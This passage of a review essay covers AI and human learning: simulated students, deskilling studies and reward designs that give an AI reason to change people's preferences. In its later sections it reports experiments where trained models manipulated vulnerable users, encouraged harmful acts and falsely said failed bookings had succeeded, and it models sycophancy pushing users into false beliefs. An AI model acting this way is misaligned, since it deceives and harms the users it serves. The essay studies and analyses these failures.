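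A model prompted to simulate a student has to behave as if it didn't know answers that it does know. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the "competence paradox". Because nothing ties the model to a fixed state of knowledge, its errors can look like an expert's random slips rather than a stable misunderstanding. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) describes an experiment in which prompts meant to weaken a model lowered its scores but did not reliably reproduce learners' errors.

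*StudentSim* (2026) summarizes studies in which simulated students solved a different proportion of problems than real students did and made different kinds of errors. Teachers also found the simulated students too attentive, too sophisticated in their language and inconsistent from one turn to the next.

Simulated students can also learn too easily. According to *AdaTutor* (2026), a simulated student can abandon its assigned misconception after unrelated feedback. Suppose a student believes that "twice as many as 5" means 5 + 2, and the tutor says only "check your addition." A real student would check, get 7 again and be puzzled, but a simulated one might drop the misconception. A tutor trained with such simulated students would get credit for useless advice.

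*AdaTutor* keeps a separate record of what a simulated student has mastered and what they misunderstand. After each message from the tutor, one call to a language model updates the record, and another uses it to write the student's reply. The researchers can then compare how the same student, in the same state, responds to different explanations.

A language model supplies the learning rule that updates the simulated student's state. Writing that state down makes it easier to check whether the student's replies fit what it is supposed to know. But the model's prediction of how an explanation changes a student's mind may still be wrong, and only data from real students can correct it. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) cites work in which training on such data made simulations substantially more faithful than prompting alone.

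### What developers say about reliance

Developers have added teaching modes to their general assistants, which ask questions and give hints before giving a full answer. OpenAI introduced a study mode in ChatGPT in July 2025, and Anthropic and Google offer similar modes in Claude and Gemini. Students can leave study mode at any time, so it depends on them wanting to learn this slower way.

The companies also publish documents about how their models should behave in general. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, in the version of January 2026, accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the constitution treats the case differently if they have said they want to improve their abilities. OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in October 2025, deals more with emotional reliance and says the assistant should support people's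 connections to the wider world. In one of its examples, a developer has asked for a tutor that gives only hints, and the tutor keeps to hints even when the student demands the solution.

Following such rules requires the kind of tracking that proved difficult in the benchmarks. The programmer might say in March that they want to learn the library, but in May, with a deadline that afternoon, just want working code. An assistant that relied only on the March note would keep teaching them. Without any memory, it wouldn't know they had wanted to learn.

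The documents are also statements of intent, so they can't show how often the models comply. Evidence from tutoring suggests that initial instructions can lose their effect over time. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* cites a study in which tutors set to teach at a given proficiency level drifted from it over long interactions.

### Whether a team needs an AI that models the person

Some researchers doubt that this tracking matters much for teamwork. Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues (2025), in *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI*, argue that researchers should study how people and AI adapt to each other instead of trying to raise AI systems' scores on theory-of-mind tests. They say an AI's ability to infer mental states made no significant difference to team performance, and that "what mattered was enhancing human understanding of the agent."

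This claim rests on an experiment in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), in which 68 people made burgers in a cooking game with an AI running on GPT-4o mini. Each person played three games with an AI that regularly wrote itself a short note about their habits and how to adapt to them, and three with an AI that didn't. The researchers also varied who could send messages. The table gives each group's average best score.

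| Who could send messages | AI without notes on the person | AI with notes on the person |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 177.2 | 180.8 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Only the AI | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |

The notes made no significant difference to scores, but they made people feel that the AI understood them better and, very slightly, that they understood the AI better.

Yin and colleagues report the null result correctly, but the experiment doesn't support the rest of their claim. Zhang and colleagues never varied how well people understood the AI independently of the notes, so they could not measure what that understanding contributed. The notes slightly improved understanding, but this didn't raise scores. Messages from the AI were another way to help people understand it, but teams without any messages did best. Players said they were too busy to read or send messages.

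The null result may also be specific to this game, in which both players could see the whole kitchen and people could adjust to the AI whether or not it adjusted to them. Zhang and colleagues also paired their AI with a rule-based partner, and the AI averaged 136 points with the notes and 115.5 without them. They call this improvement significant, but each condition had only ten games and the scores varied widely. A rough t-test on the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.12, which is only weak evidence that the notes helped.

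In the bottle-clearing experiment described earlier, teams scored higher when the robot correctly predicted how people would adapt, which is further evidence that modelling the person can help. The team's score in that task depended on what the person had learned so far. In the burger game, the AI had little to gain from knowing what the player had learned, and the notes described the player's habits without estimating how their skill was changing.

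Yin and colleagues make a stronger case when they criticize tests that only ask questions about mental states. They cite a study in which GPT-4 answered about 90% of such questions correctly but predicted behaviour correctly only about half the time. STALE found a similar gap between recognizing that a fact is outdated and acting on it. *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior* (Shaji, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) reports that language-model agents in a shared game took their partner's perspective and asked for clarification without special training. These behaviours may indicate that the agents have some model of their partner, but an agent can talk about its partner's beliefs and still be wrong about them.

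## When assistance weakens the skill it supports

Suppose a programmer has relied on an assistant for two months and can't write a database query alone. They may never have learned how, they may have become rusty, or they may have decided they would always have an assistant and spent the time learning something else.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, looks at how a person's unassisted performance changes over a period of using AI. Someone whose unassisted score rises from 40% to 50%, but would have reached 70% without AI, has failed to acquire some skill despite improving. Someone who falls from 70% to 60% has lost skill. An AI needs a test from before it began helping to detect a loss. Detecting a failure to acquire skill requires an estimate of how the person would have progressed alone, which usually comes from a comparison group. Neither measurement shows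 whether the person minds, so the AI would have to ask.

### Fewer mistakes to learn from

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to do two short tasks with or without a GPT-4o assistant. The tasks used Trio, a Python library new to all of them. Everyone could search the web, and the assistant could write complete solutions. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to InfoQ (2026), a software news site. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.010), but the AI group didn't finish the tasks significantly faster.

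Nobody knew Trio beforehand, so this was a failure to acquire a skill. Shen and Tamkin think much of it happened because people using AI ran into fewer errors. The median programmer ran into three errors without AI and one with it, and some of these errors forced people to work out how Trio runs several functions at once. The gap in quiz scores was largest on debugging questions. Their explanation is plausible, although the experiment didn't vary the number of errors separately.

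Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and grouped the AI users by how they had worked.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions, then had it write the code for the second task | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
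| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to work, so better programmers may have asked better questions. But the table shows why an AI can't judge learning only by who wrote the code. The two people in the last row let the AI write it and still did well on the quiz. Counting keystrokes would be no better, because people who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it.

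To detect whether its help is weakening a person's skill, an AI would need to record what the person tried before asking, which errors came up, and who found and fixed them. It would also need to check whether the person could explain or change the result.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) found a similar problem in school mathematics. The randomized trial involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site. Students practised without AI, with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, or with a guarded version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. Students with the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but then scored 17% lower on an exam taken without AI. Students with the guarded version solved 127% more practice problems but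 did no better on the exam than those who had practised alone, according to KQED, an American public broadcaster. The hints seem to have prevented the harm without adding any learning.

Whether people can ask for answers matters too. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, describes a trial by Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani in which more than 200 chess students trained with a purpose-built AI tutor for three months. All of them received automatic tips at important moments, and a randomly chosen group could also ask for help at any time, including the best move. This group improved by 30% and the others by 64%. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the programmers' table, but both groups had AI, so the trial doesn't show whether either learned more than it would have without it.

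People may also learn less because they give up sooner. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomized online experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, people practised 12 fraction problems, with or without help from GPT-5, and then tried three alone. Those who had practised with AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, compared with 73% and 11% for those who had practised without it.

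However, Liu and colleagues' first experiment excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, and weak participants in the AI group could pass that check by copying the AI's answers. Exclusions removed about 25% of the group without AI but only 3% of the group with it. The second experiment avoided this problem by screening people with an unaided pretest. The gap in problems solved shrank to 71% with AI against 77% without, which was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was no longer significant. The second experiment's effect of −0.19 standard deviations is the better estimate, but Fan's review quotes about −0.42, which matches the first.

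Participants probably had less useful practice or made less effort, since they are unlikely to have forgotten how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour. Their pay did not depend on correct answers, so they had little reason to persist. An AI could look for a drop in persistence by comparing, early and late in a session, how long someone works on a problem before asking for help or skipping it.

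### Credit for the AI's work

Someone who edits an AI's draft might come to believe that they could have written it, just as the newcomer credited the robot arm's whole movement to their own command.

There is less evidence for this with language models. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) compared students' ChatGPT logs with what they reported a week later. According to the logs, 29% of the group allowed to use AI had asked it to draft text, but only 17% reported this. Some may have forgotten or preferred not to say so, which is different from believing the work was their own. CHATS-Lab's *Human–AI Coevolution*, an index of research, summarizes a study of 1,291 writing sessions in which AI suggestions led people, without their awareness, to evaluate ideas more than produce them.

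The AI can't detect this mistake from a log of who did what, because the mistake is in the person's account of the work. It would need to ask the person which parts they could have done alone, then let them try one. In shared control, it could ask where the arm would have stopped without help.

### A skill that goes unused

The best-known evidence that AI may erode an established skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting growths. They analysed more than 1,400 colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 28.4% of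 the colonoscopies before and 22.4% after. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher, reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop.

This study is observational. Once the centres had the software, they randomly assigned colonoscopies to use it or not, but they did not randomise which doctors became used to AI. A change in patients or workload over the same months could have caused some of the drop. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) warned against concluding that AI alone had caused it. A comparison with centres that never adopted the software would have helped separate these possible causes.

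Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any ability. They could have got used to waiting for the software to mark a growth, and so looked less carefully when it was off. Romańczyk suspected over-reliance, according to Fortune (2025). A reminder to search carefully might fix that habit at once, whereas lost skill would take practice to recover. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different endoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's results "a reassuring signal".

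The Polish result is relevant to the earlier question of whether a programmer who reads database queries every day is practising how to write them. The doctors kept doing colonoscopies, so if their skill really declined, working with the software was not a full substitute for searching alone. A learning-aware AI would therefore need to record separately when someone last did a task with help and when they last did it alone. It would also need a baseline from before the help began and occasional unaided tests on comparable cases.

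### Misplaced confidence

People who don't realize they have learned less have no reason to change how they use AI. Knowledge at Wharton reports that in the Turkish trial, students who used AI, including high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning.

AI doesn't always make people overconfident. In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who used AI rated their own learning lower than those who didn't, and some said they had felt lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. Contractor and Reyes found that students with access to AI scored higher on the test than other students but rated their knowledge about the same.

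An assistant that agrees too readily may be riskier. CHATS-Lab summarizes an experiment in which 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule about number sequences. Feedback from an unmodified language model made participants more confident but less likely to find the rule. Participants who saw unbiased examples found it five times as often.

To detect misplaced confidence, an AI needs a person's prediction of how well they will do without help and their actual unaided result. If someone expects to get 80% right alone and gets 50%, they are overconfident by 30 percentage points. Ratings of how helpful the AI was would not show this gap.

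### When AI helps people learn

The trial by Contractor and Reyes used the same model as Shen and Tamkin's, GPT-4o, but had the opposite result. Contractor and Reyes randomly assigned 211 American undergraduates to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it with or without AI. All the students then took a test without AI. Those who had been allowed to use AI for the essay and learning scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%.

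Some students broke the rules during this test, and more of them were in the AI group. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for about a fifth of the gain. Excluding everyone who admitted a violation cuts the effect from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the test a week later.

Incentives may explain why the students learned more with AI and the programmers learned less. The students' main task was to learn, and each correct test answer earned them a ticket in a prize draw. Both groups had the same 35-minute limit, and those with AI spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching. The programmers received a flat fee and were told to work as fast as possible. Neither trial varied the incentives, so this explanation is untested.

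Contractor and Reyes explain their result with a model in which AI makes reading and searching more productive when it acts as a tutor, but weakens the student's reason to do either when it acts as a ghostwriter, since the essay will be good anyway. Most of their students used it as a tutor. Only 9% of the AI users, perhaps seven people, mainly had it write for them, and their essays were no better than the control group's once the AI was taken away.

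Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.29. The harmful results are therefore not typical of the field. But many of these studies tested systems built for teaching, so the average is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of one such system, a guarded AI tutor, with more than 6,000 American middle-school students. Students used mathematics software with or without the tutor. Some also had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, so copying one answer wasn't enough. Students with the tutor attempted fewer questions but were more likely to succeed on their next attempt after a mistake. Fewer attempts therefore need not mean less learning if the AI helps people understand each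 mistake.

An AI can also leave the whole task to the person and comment on their attempt. Fan describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations across most measures.

Results for professional work are mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers, but not of junior ones. Senior lawyers may know enough to recognize what is good in a draft and learn from it, while junior lawyers, who have more to learn, may not. However, law students who used AI early in a task did better in later unaided work, as one of the researchers explains in *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an American Arbitration Association podcast episode.

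### Results after a delay

Few trials test people again after more than a day. The next table gives the later results of four that did.

| Study | What the AI group was compared with | Delay | Later result for the AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor and Reyes | Same study time without AI | One week | 3.9 percentage points higher (p = 0.068) |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues | Same software and three-in-a-row rule, without AI | One week | About 3 points higher on one practised question, marginally significant |
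| Poulidis and colleagues, chess | Automatic tips only | Weeks | Still behind if they could request help |
| Barcaui, as Fan reports | Traditional study | 45 days | 11 points lower |

The two gains are small and statistically uncertain. Barcaui's study had the longest delay and the worst result, but its 120 participants also had unrestricted use of a chatbot, so the delay may not explain the result. What people do during the delay also affects what they retain. In *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) followed undergraduates for seven weeks after a lesson that began with AI-assisted practice problems. Whether the gains lasted depended on how the later practice with AI was structured.

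Observational data cover longer periods. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analyses millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. According to Fan's summary, students spent less time on problems that AI could solve, their scores on supervised retention tests fell, and their unsupervised scores rose. We would expect this pattern if students were handing work to AI, though other changes over those years may have contributed.

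### Which skills are worth keeping

The main argument for letting users decide what to practise is that they have limited time and usually know more about their own plans than an AI does. A programmer who will never use Trio again, for example, loses little by not learning it. An AI that insisted on teaching would slow users down on work they may have good reason to hand over. Even Shen and Tamkin, who worry about lost skills, expect remembering exact function syntax to matter less as AI coding tools spread.

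It isn't always clear what deferring to the user means, though. In interviews, the chess students said they knew that asking for too much help would harm their learning. Yet by the end of the three months, those who could ask for the best move were doing so every three or four moves. An AI could defer to what they wanted at that moment by granting each request, or to what they said they wanted overall by limiting requests. It could also let users choose a limit in advance, such as a 30-second wait before each hint, so that they still make the decision but do so before reaching a difficult position.

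The argument for protecting a skill is strongest when other people depend on it. Shen and Tamkin point out that programmers need to debug code to catch an AI's errors, and the AI users in their study did worst at debugging. They expect a larger effect from more autonomous coding tools, which leave less for the person to do. A doctor may also have to work without AI when the software fails. In both cases, other people share the risk when someone saves time by not practising.

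Practising without AI can also mean missing adenomas that AI would have helped find. Suppose, for illustration, that doctors find adenomas in 30% of patients with AI, in 28% without it if they are in practice, and in 22% without it if they are out of practice. Suppose also that doing 100 of every 1,000 colonoscopies without AI keeps them in practice. They would then find adenomas in two fewer patients. If the software failed, doctors in practice would find adenomas in six more patients per 100 colonoscopies than doctors out of practice. The hospital would therefore find adenomas in more patients overall only if the software were unavailable for more than about 33 of every 1,000 colonoscopies. This calculation leaves out the value of being able to spot the software's errors, which could justify practice even if the software were always available.

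A hospital or professional body is better placed to make this decision than an individual doctor or the AI, because it is responsible for patients and can see how often the software fails. It could require regular unaided tests, as a medical review in the CHATS-Lab index recommends. When a skill affects only the user, there is much less reason to overrule their choice.

Employers may have the wrong incentives, however. Cline (2026) describes how junior lawyers become experts by drafting documents, receiving detailed corrections from senior colleagues, and revising. A firm that gives the drafting to an AI saves money now, but in ten years it may have fewer lawyers who can check the AI's work. If lawyers often change firms, each firm also has reason to hope another will pay for the training. *The Augmentation Trap* (2026), as summarized by CHATS-Lab, models how rational use of AI can still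 lower a worker's productivity in the long run. For example, if AI raises output by 30% at any level of skill, but using it eventually reduces the worker's skill by 30%, output ends up at 1.3 × 0.7 = 91% of its original level.

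## When an AI is rewarded for changing the person

A hospital that wants its software to help doctors maintain their skills could reward the software for how well the doctors perform without it. This would create an incentive for the software to change the doctors, which is the aim in this case. But any reward that depends on a person's state can create an influence incentive, where the software can score higher by changing the person, whether or not the change is good for them.

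Tian and colleagues used such a reward in the simulations where a robot taught people about its physics. When θ is a single number, the reward is

robot's reward = −(θ − θ*)² − (executed command − person's command)²

Here θ* is the target. The first term penalizes the gap between the person's state and the target, and the second penalizes interference.

The newcomer at the robot arm believes that it moves 1 cm per unit, but it actually moves 0.4, so the first penalty is 0.36. If an attempt moves their belief to 0.7, the penalty falls to 0.09. Now let θ be where someone wants to put an object, in metres from the end of a table. Their choice is 1 metre and the robot's target is 0.4. The penalty is again 0.36, and a robot that gets them to settle for 0.7 reduces it to 0.09. The formula gives the same reduction for changing what someone wants as for teaching them how the arm moves.

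Deleting the first term doesn't remove the incentive. In the tray simulation described earlier, the robot's reward had no such term, and the robot still changed the person's goal because that saved it effort later.

### Telling teaching from steering

Anyone with a ruler can check how far the arm moves and find out if the robot has the wrong value. Measuring can't settle where an object ought to go, although facts can bear on the choice. For example, a robot that knows a tray is full can show the person and let them decide. Even when a robot is teaching something true, not every method is acceptable, since teaching by exaggeration briefly gives the person false evidence.

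Consent matters partly because learning to use the arm means missing the cup a few times. Someone who only wants their coffee hasn't agreed to that, unlike someone who asked to learn.

A practical test is whether the influence would still work if the person knew about it. Pointing out a full tray would still work, but pulling the arm towards another tray until the person gives in might not.

Endorsement is harder to use. A student who resented piano lessons may be glad of them later, but someone an AI has talked into a conspiracy theory may also be glad to have been persuaded. Approval is weak evidence that an influence was good if the influence produced the approval. Asking beforehand avoids this problem, but people often can't judge the value of something they haven't learned yet.

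### Bob before and after

Carroll and colleagues study this difficulty with a formalism called the dynamic-reward MDP. It has a reward function for each state θ that the person could be in, and the AI's actions can change both θ and the outside situation. Each reward function can score any step, including steps that occur while the person is in a different state.

In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see them, but seeing them would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who wants more. He would remain one as long as the AI kept showing them to him, and would return to his natural state if it did nothing.

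| Who is scoring | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the AI never to show him the content, even if he were converted, while converted Bob wants the AI always to show it. No policy is best by both sets of scores, so Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous. A designer can treat θ as part of the state, as Tian and colleagues do, but still has to decide which set of scores to use.

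One natural choice is to score each step by Bob's state at that moment. Converting him then loses 100 points at the first step and gains 100 at every later one, while doing nothing gains 10 at each step. Over two steps, conversion totals 0 and inaction 20. Over three, the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten they are 800 and 100. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him.

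Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for finite, deterministic problems in which the person has two possible states of mind and cannot return from the second to the first. If the average reward per step after the change can exceed the best average without the change, influencing the person is optimal over a long enough horizon.

Concluding from these numbers that Bob is better off converted assumes that 100 points from converted Bob mean the same as 100 from natural Bob. Comparing their scores also gives each version a reason to exaggerate. To prevent his conversion over ten steps, natural Bob would have to rate the first exposure below −800. Converted Bob could respond by raising his own scores, and the escalation could continue without end.

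Another of their examples shows a more serious problem with this way of scoring. The person's original self gives inaction 5 points and influence 0, while their changed self gives them 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction, but over ten steps, an AI that influences the person until the last step collects 185 points, compared with 50 for leaving them alone. The AI does what neither self wants because the changed self scores both options higher.

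Scoring every step by Bob's initial state protects him if he starts out natural. But if he starts out converted, the AI will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he loses interest by chance, it will convert him again, against his wishes at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every month what he wants might not help, because if the AI has kept him converted, he would ask for more conspiracy theories.

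Lock-in can also stop a teammate from learning. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which doing a job makes the player like it more. Each onion the player delivers moves their preference halfway towards onions, and each plate moves it halfway back towards plates. A robot rewarded according to a plate-lover's initial preferences has a reason to block their first onion, in case they come to enjoy delivering onions. A robot rewarded at each moment according to the player's current preferences might instead block the plates until the player prefers onions, because every soup needs three onions but only one plate, so an onion-lover has more to enjoy.

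### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged, but exercise would energize her, and she would then welcome the nudges. Carroll and colleagues give her example the same rewards and transitions as Bob's. Many people would find it more acceptable to nudge Diana than to convert Bob, but any rule that uses only the rewards and transitions must treat the two cases alike.

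The table leaves out the relevant difference between Diana and Bob. Diana may have asked for a trainer, knowing that she would sometimes resist, while Bob made no such request. She could also check after a month whether she was fitter. A designer could add Diana's request to the model, but would first have to decide that it should count for more than her present objection.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose scores count.

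| Objective | Whose scores count | Result for Bob, starting natural | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Converts him if planning three or more steps ahead | Favours turning people into versions that give higher scores |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts him, even in one step | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Can lock in a bad starting point |
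| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that path |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided the AI doesn't alter how they change | Leaves him alone | Rules out most teaching |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Can't plan, and still allows quick manipulation |
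| Privileged reward | One version that the designer picks | Depends on the version | Someone has to pick |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

Several objectives that work for Bob fail for Derek, an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he will come to hate the life once he has it. An AI that scores outcomes by his initial values will push him into poetry and keep him there. The natural shifts reward leads to the same result, because without the AI he would have kept his ambition. An AI whose objective is based on a person's present values may therefore still change those values.

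ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, is the most cautious. "UD" stands for "unambiguously desirable", which means that every version of the person rates the AI's policy at least as highly as having the AI do nothing. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that can't be made better for one version without making it worse for another. This still allows some influence, as when Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The cook, the teacher and the undecided Taylor all agree that staying stuck is worst, so the AI may persuade Taylor toward either career. In Bob's and Diana's cases, only inaction passes, because natural Bob and tired Diana rate every other policy below it.

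The veto would also block some ordinary teaching. A student who hates practising scales, but would later be grateful for the practice, is in Diana's position. ParetoUD suits an AI that starts conversations with strangers better than it suits a tutor someone has hired.

### Longer and shorter horizons

Bob is safe from an AI that looks only one or two steps ahead. A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps and can remove the incentive for slower schemes, but it also keeps the AI from accounting for long-term harm. Clickbait gets more engagement at first but disappoints people later, so a recommender that looks one step ahead will choose it. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

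Lengthening the horizon can then make other kinds of influence worthwhile, such as encouraging addiction. In one of their constructed examples, influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, while inaction earns 1 point per step. Influence earns more in total over horizons of 6 to 15 steps, and inaction earns more over shorter or longer ones. A designer would have to know these numbers to choose a safe horizon, and they would differ between kinds of influence in the same product.

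A system's horizon can also be hard to determine. Suppose a recommender picks each video by predicting the total time the user will then spend watching, and its developers keep retraining it on the results. It plans only one choice ahead, but under idealized conditions it ends up with the same policy as a long-term planner.

The 2026 proposal by Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues to score an assistant on a whole interaction, described earlier, has the same problem. An assistant rewarded this way could score higher by making the user easier to please, unless the designers specify which of the user's changing evaluations count.

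### Training on users' approval

Carroll and colleagues liken the standard training of language models on human feedback to final reward, because people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced their judgement. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model is trained on feedback from users it can influence.

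The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. It talked to simulated users, and another language model supplied the users' feedback. They trained it on the conversations with the best and worst ratings, then repeated the cycle with the updated model. The conversations covered therapy, travel bookings, politics and advice on whether to try something harmful.

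Within a few cycles, the model learned to do harmful things that earned approval. It encouraged therapy users who wanted to return to drugs or violence, and it agreed with even extreme political views. When a booking failed, it sometimes told users that the booking had succeeded, since they couldn't see the error. Users who were unsure about trying something harmful heard less about the dangers and tried it more often.

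That last case resembles Bob's, because the simulated users enjoyed the harmful choice and rated the rest of the conversation higher. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic. The lies about bookings are different, because the model gained approval by hiding a fact, without changing anyone's values.

In a further test, only a small share of therapy users would reward harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour and give everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, as long as some cue predicted who would approve.

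The model inferred what kind of person it was talking to and adapted its reply. This is a kind of user modelling, though nobody had built a user model. A good tutor adapts in the same way, but training had rewarded the model for exploiting the differences between users.

When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They caution that such reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply.

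They also tried two ways of preventing the harm. Mixing in standard safety data made little difference, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training examples. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but sometimes had side effects. In the booking conversations, this filter stopped the model from learning to lie, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which is harder to detect.

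These behaviours emerged even though training rewarded results only one or two turns ahead. Rewarding results up to ten turns ahead did not significantly increase harm, but the researchers attribute this to unstable training. Similar behaviour appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The experiments used only simulated users, so they show that models can learn to identify and exploit people who reward harmful replies, but not how common such people are. Evidence from real people is narrower. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to convince paid raters that wrong answers to factual and coding questions were right. Models usually have less information about a rater than about a regular user.

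### How agreement can change beliefs

A sycophantic assistant, which tends to agree with its users, can strengthen their false beliefs without aiming to. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models how this could happen even to someone who reasons perfectly from what they hear.

Suppose a vaccine is safe and the user starts undecided. In each round, they voice an opinion, picked at random in proportion to how strongly they believe it. The chatbot has two relevant facts, each with a 60% chance of supporting safety and a 40% chance of suggesting danger. It replies either impartially, by reporting one of these facts at random, or sycophantically, by reporting whatever best supports the user's latest opinion, which may be made up. The user assumes every reply is impartial and updates by Bayes' rule.

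Each reply multiplies the user's odds by 1.5 in the direction it supports. A user who starts at even odds reaches 99% confidence once one side has had twelve more replies than the other. A user who happens to voice doubt early hears reasons for doubt, which makes them more likely to voice it again and hear more.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 levels of sycophancy, and counted how often users became 99% sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It was significantly more common even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and it happened in half of the conversations when every reply was. A chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion, misled fewer users at every level.

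Requiring the chatbot to tell the truth reduced the problem but didn't end it. Suppose a user is already convinced that the vaccine is dangerous. An impartial reply supports that belief 40% of the time. A truthful sycophant can choose between two facts, and both contradict the belief 36% of the time, so it can support the belief the other 64%. By this arithmetic, a convinced user hears more true facts for the falsehood than against it once about 42% of replies are sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues cite a figure of 50–70% for leading models at the time, though they call it only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

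*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) extends this work with equations in which a user's belief can settle into either of two stable states, one of them delusional. In such a model, a user in the delusional state may stay there even after the assistant becomes less agreeable, so preventing a delusion would be easier than reversing one.

Both papers are theoretical. Real people may resist a spiral better than the ideal reasoner that Chandra and colleagues present as an upper limit. Their simulated user has no friends, newspapers or doctor to consult, and never ends the conversation early. Real people may also update more slowly, as participants did in the delegation experiment, which would slow the spiral.

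The hidden-rule experiment mentioned earlier found misplaced confidence of this kind in real people, but its task was short and had no personal importance to them. Chandra and colleagues also cite almost 300 documented cases of people who became confident in outlandish beliefs after long chatbot conversations. Those cases show that the pattern occurs, but without a comparison group we can't tell how often the chatbot caused it.

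### Remedies and their costs

A designer could penalize the AI for any change it causes, measured against how the person would have changed without it. When the newcomer practises alone, their belief about the arm goes from 1 to 0.7 and then 0.55. With exaggeration, it goes to 0.6 and then to the correct 0.4. Over the two attempts, teaching reduces the total squared error from 0.1125 to 0.04, a gain of 0.0725. The penalty applies to the squared differences between the taught and solo beliefs, which add up to 0.0325. Leaving interference aside, teaching stops being worthwhile if the AI weights the penalty more than about 2.2 times as heavily as the error.

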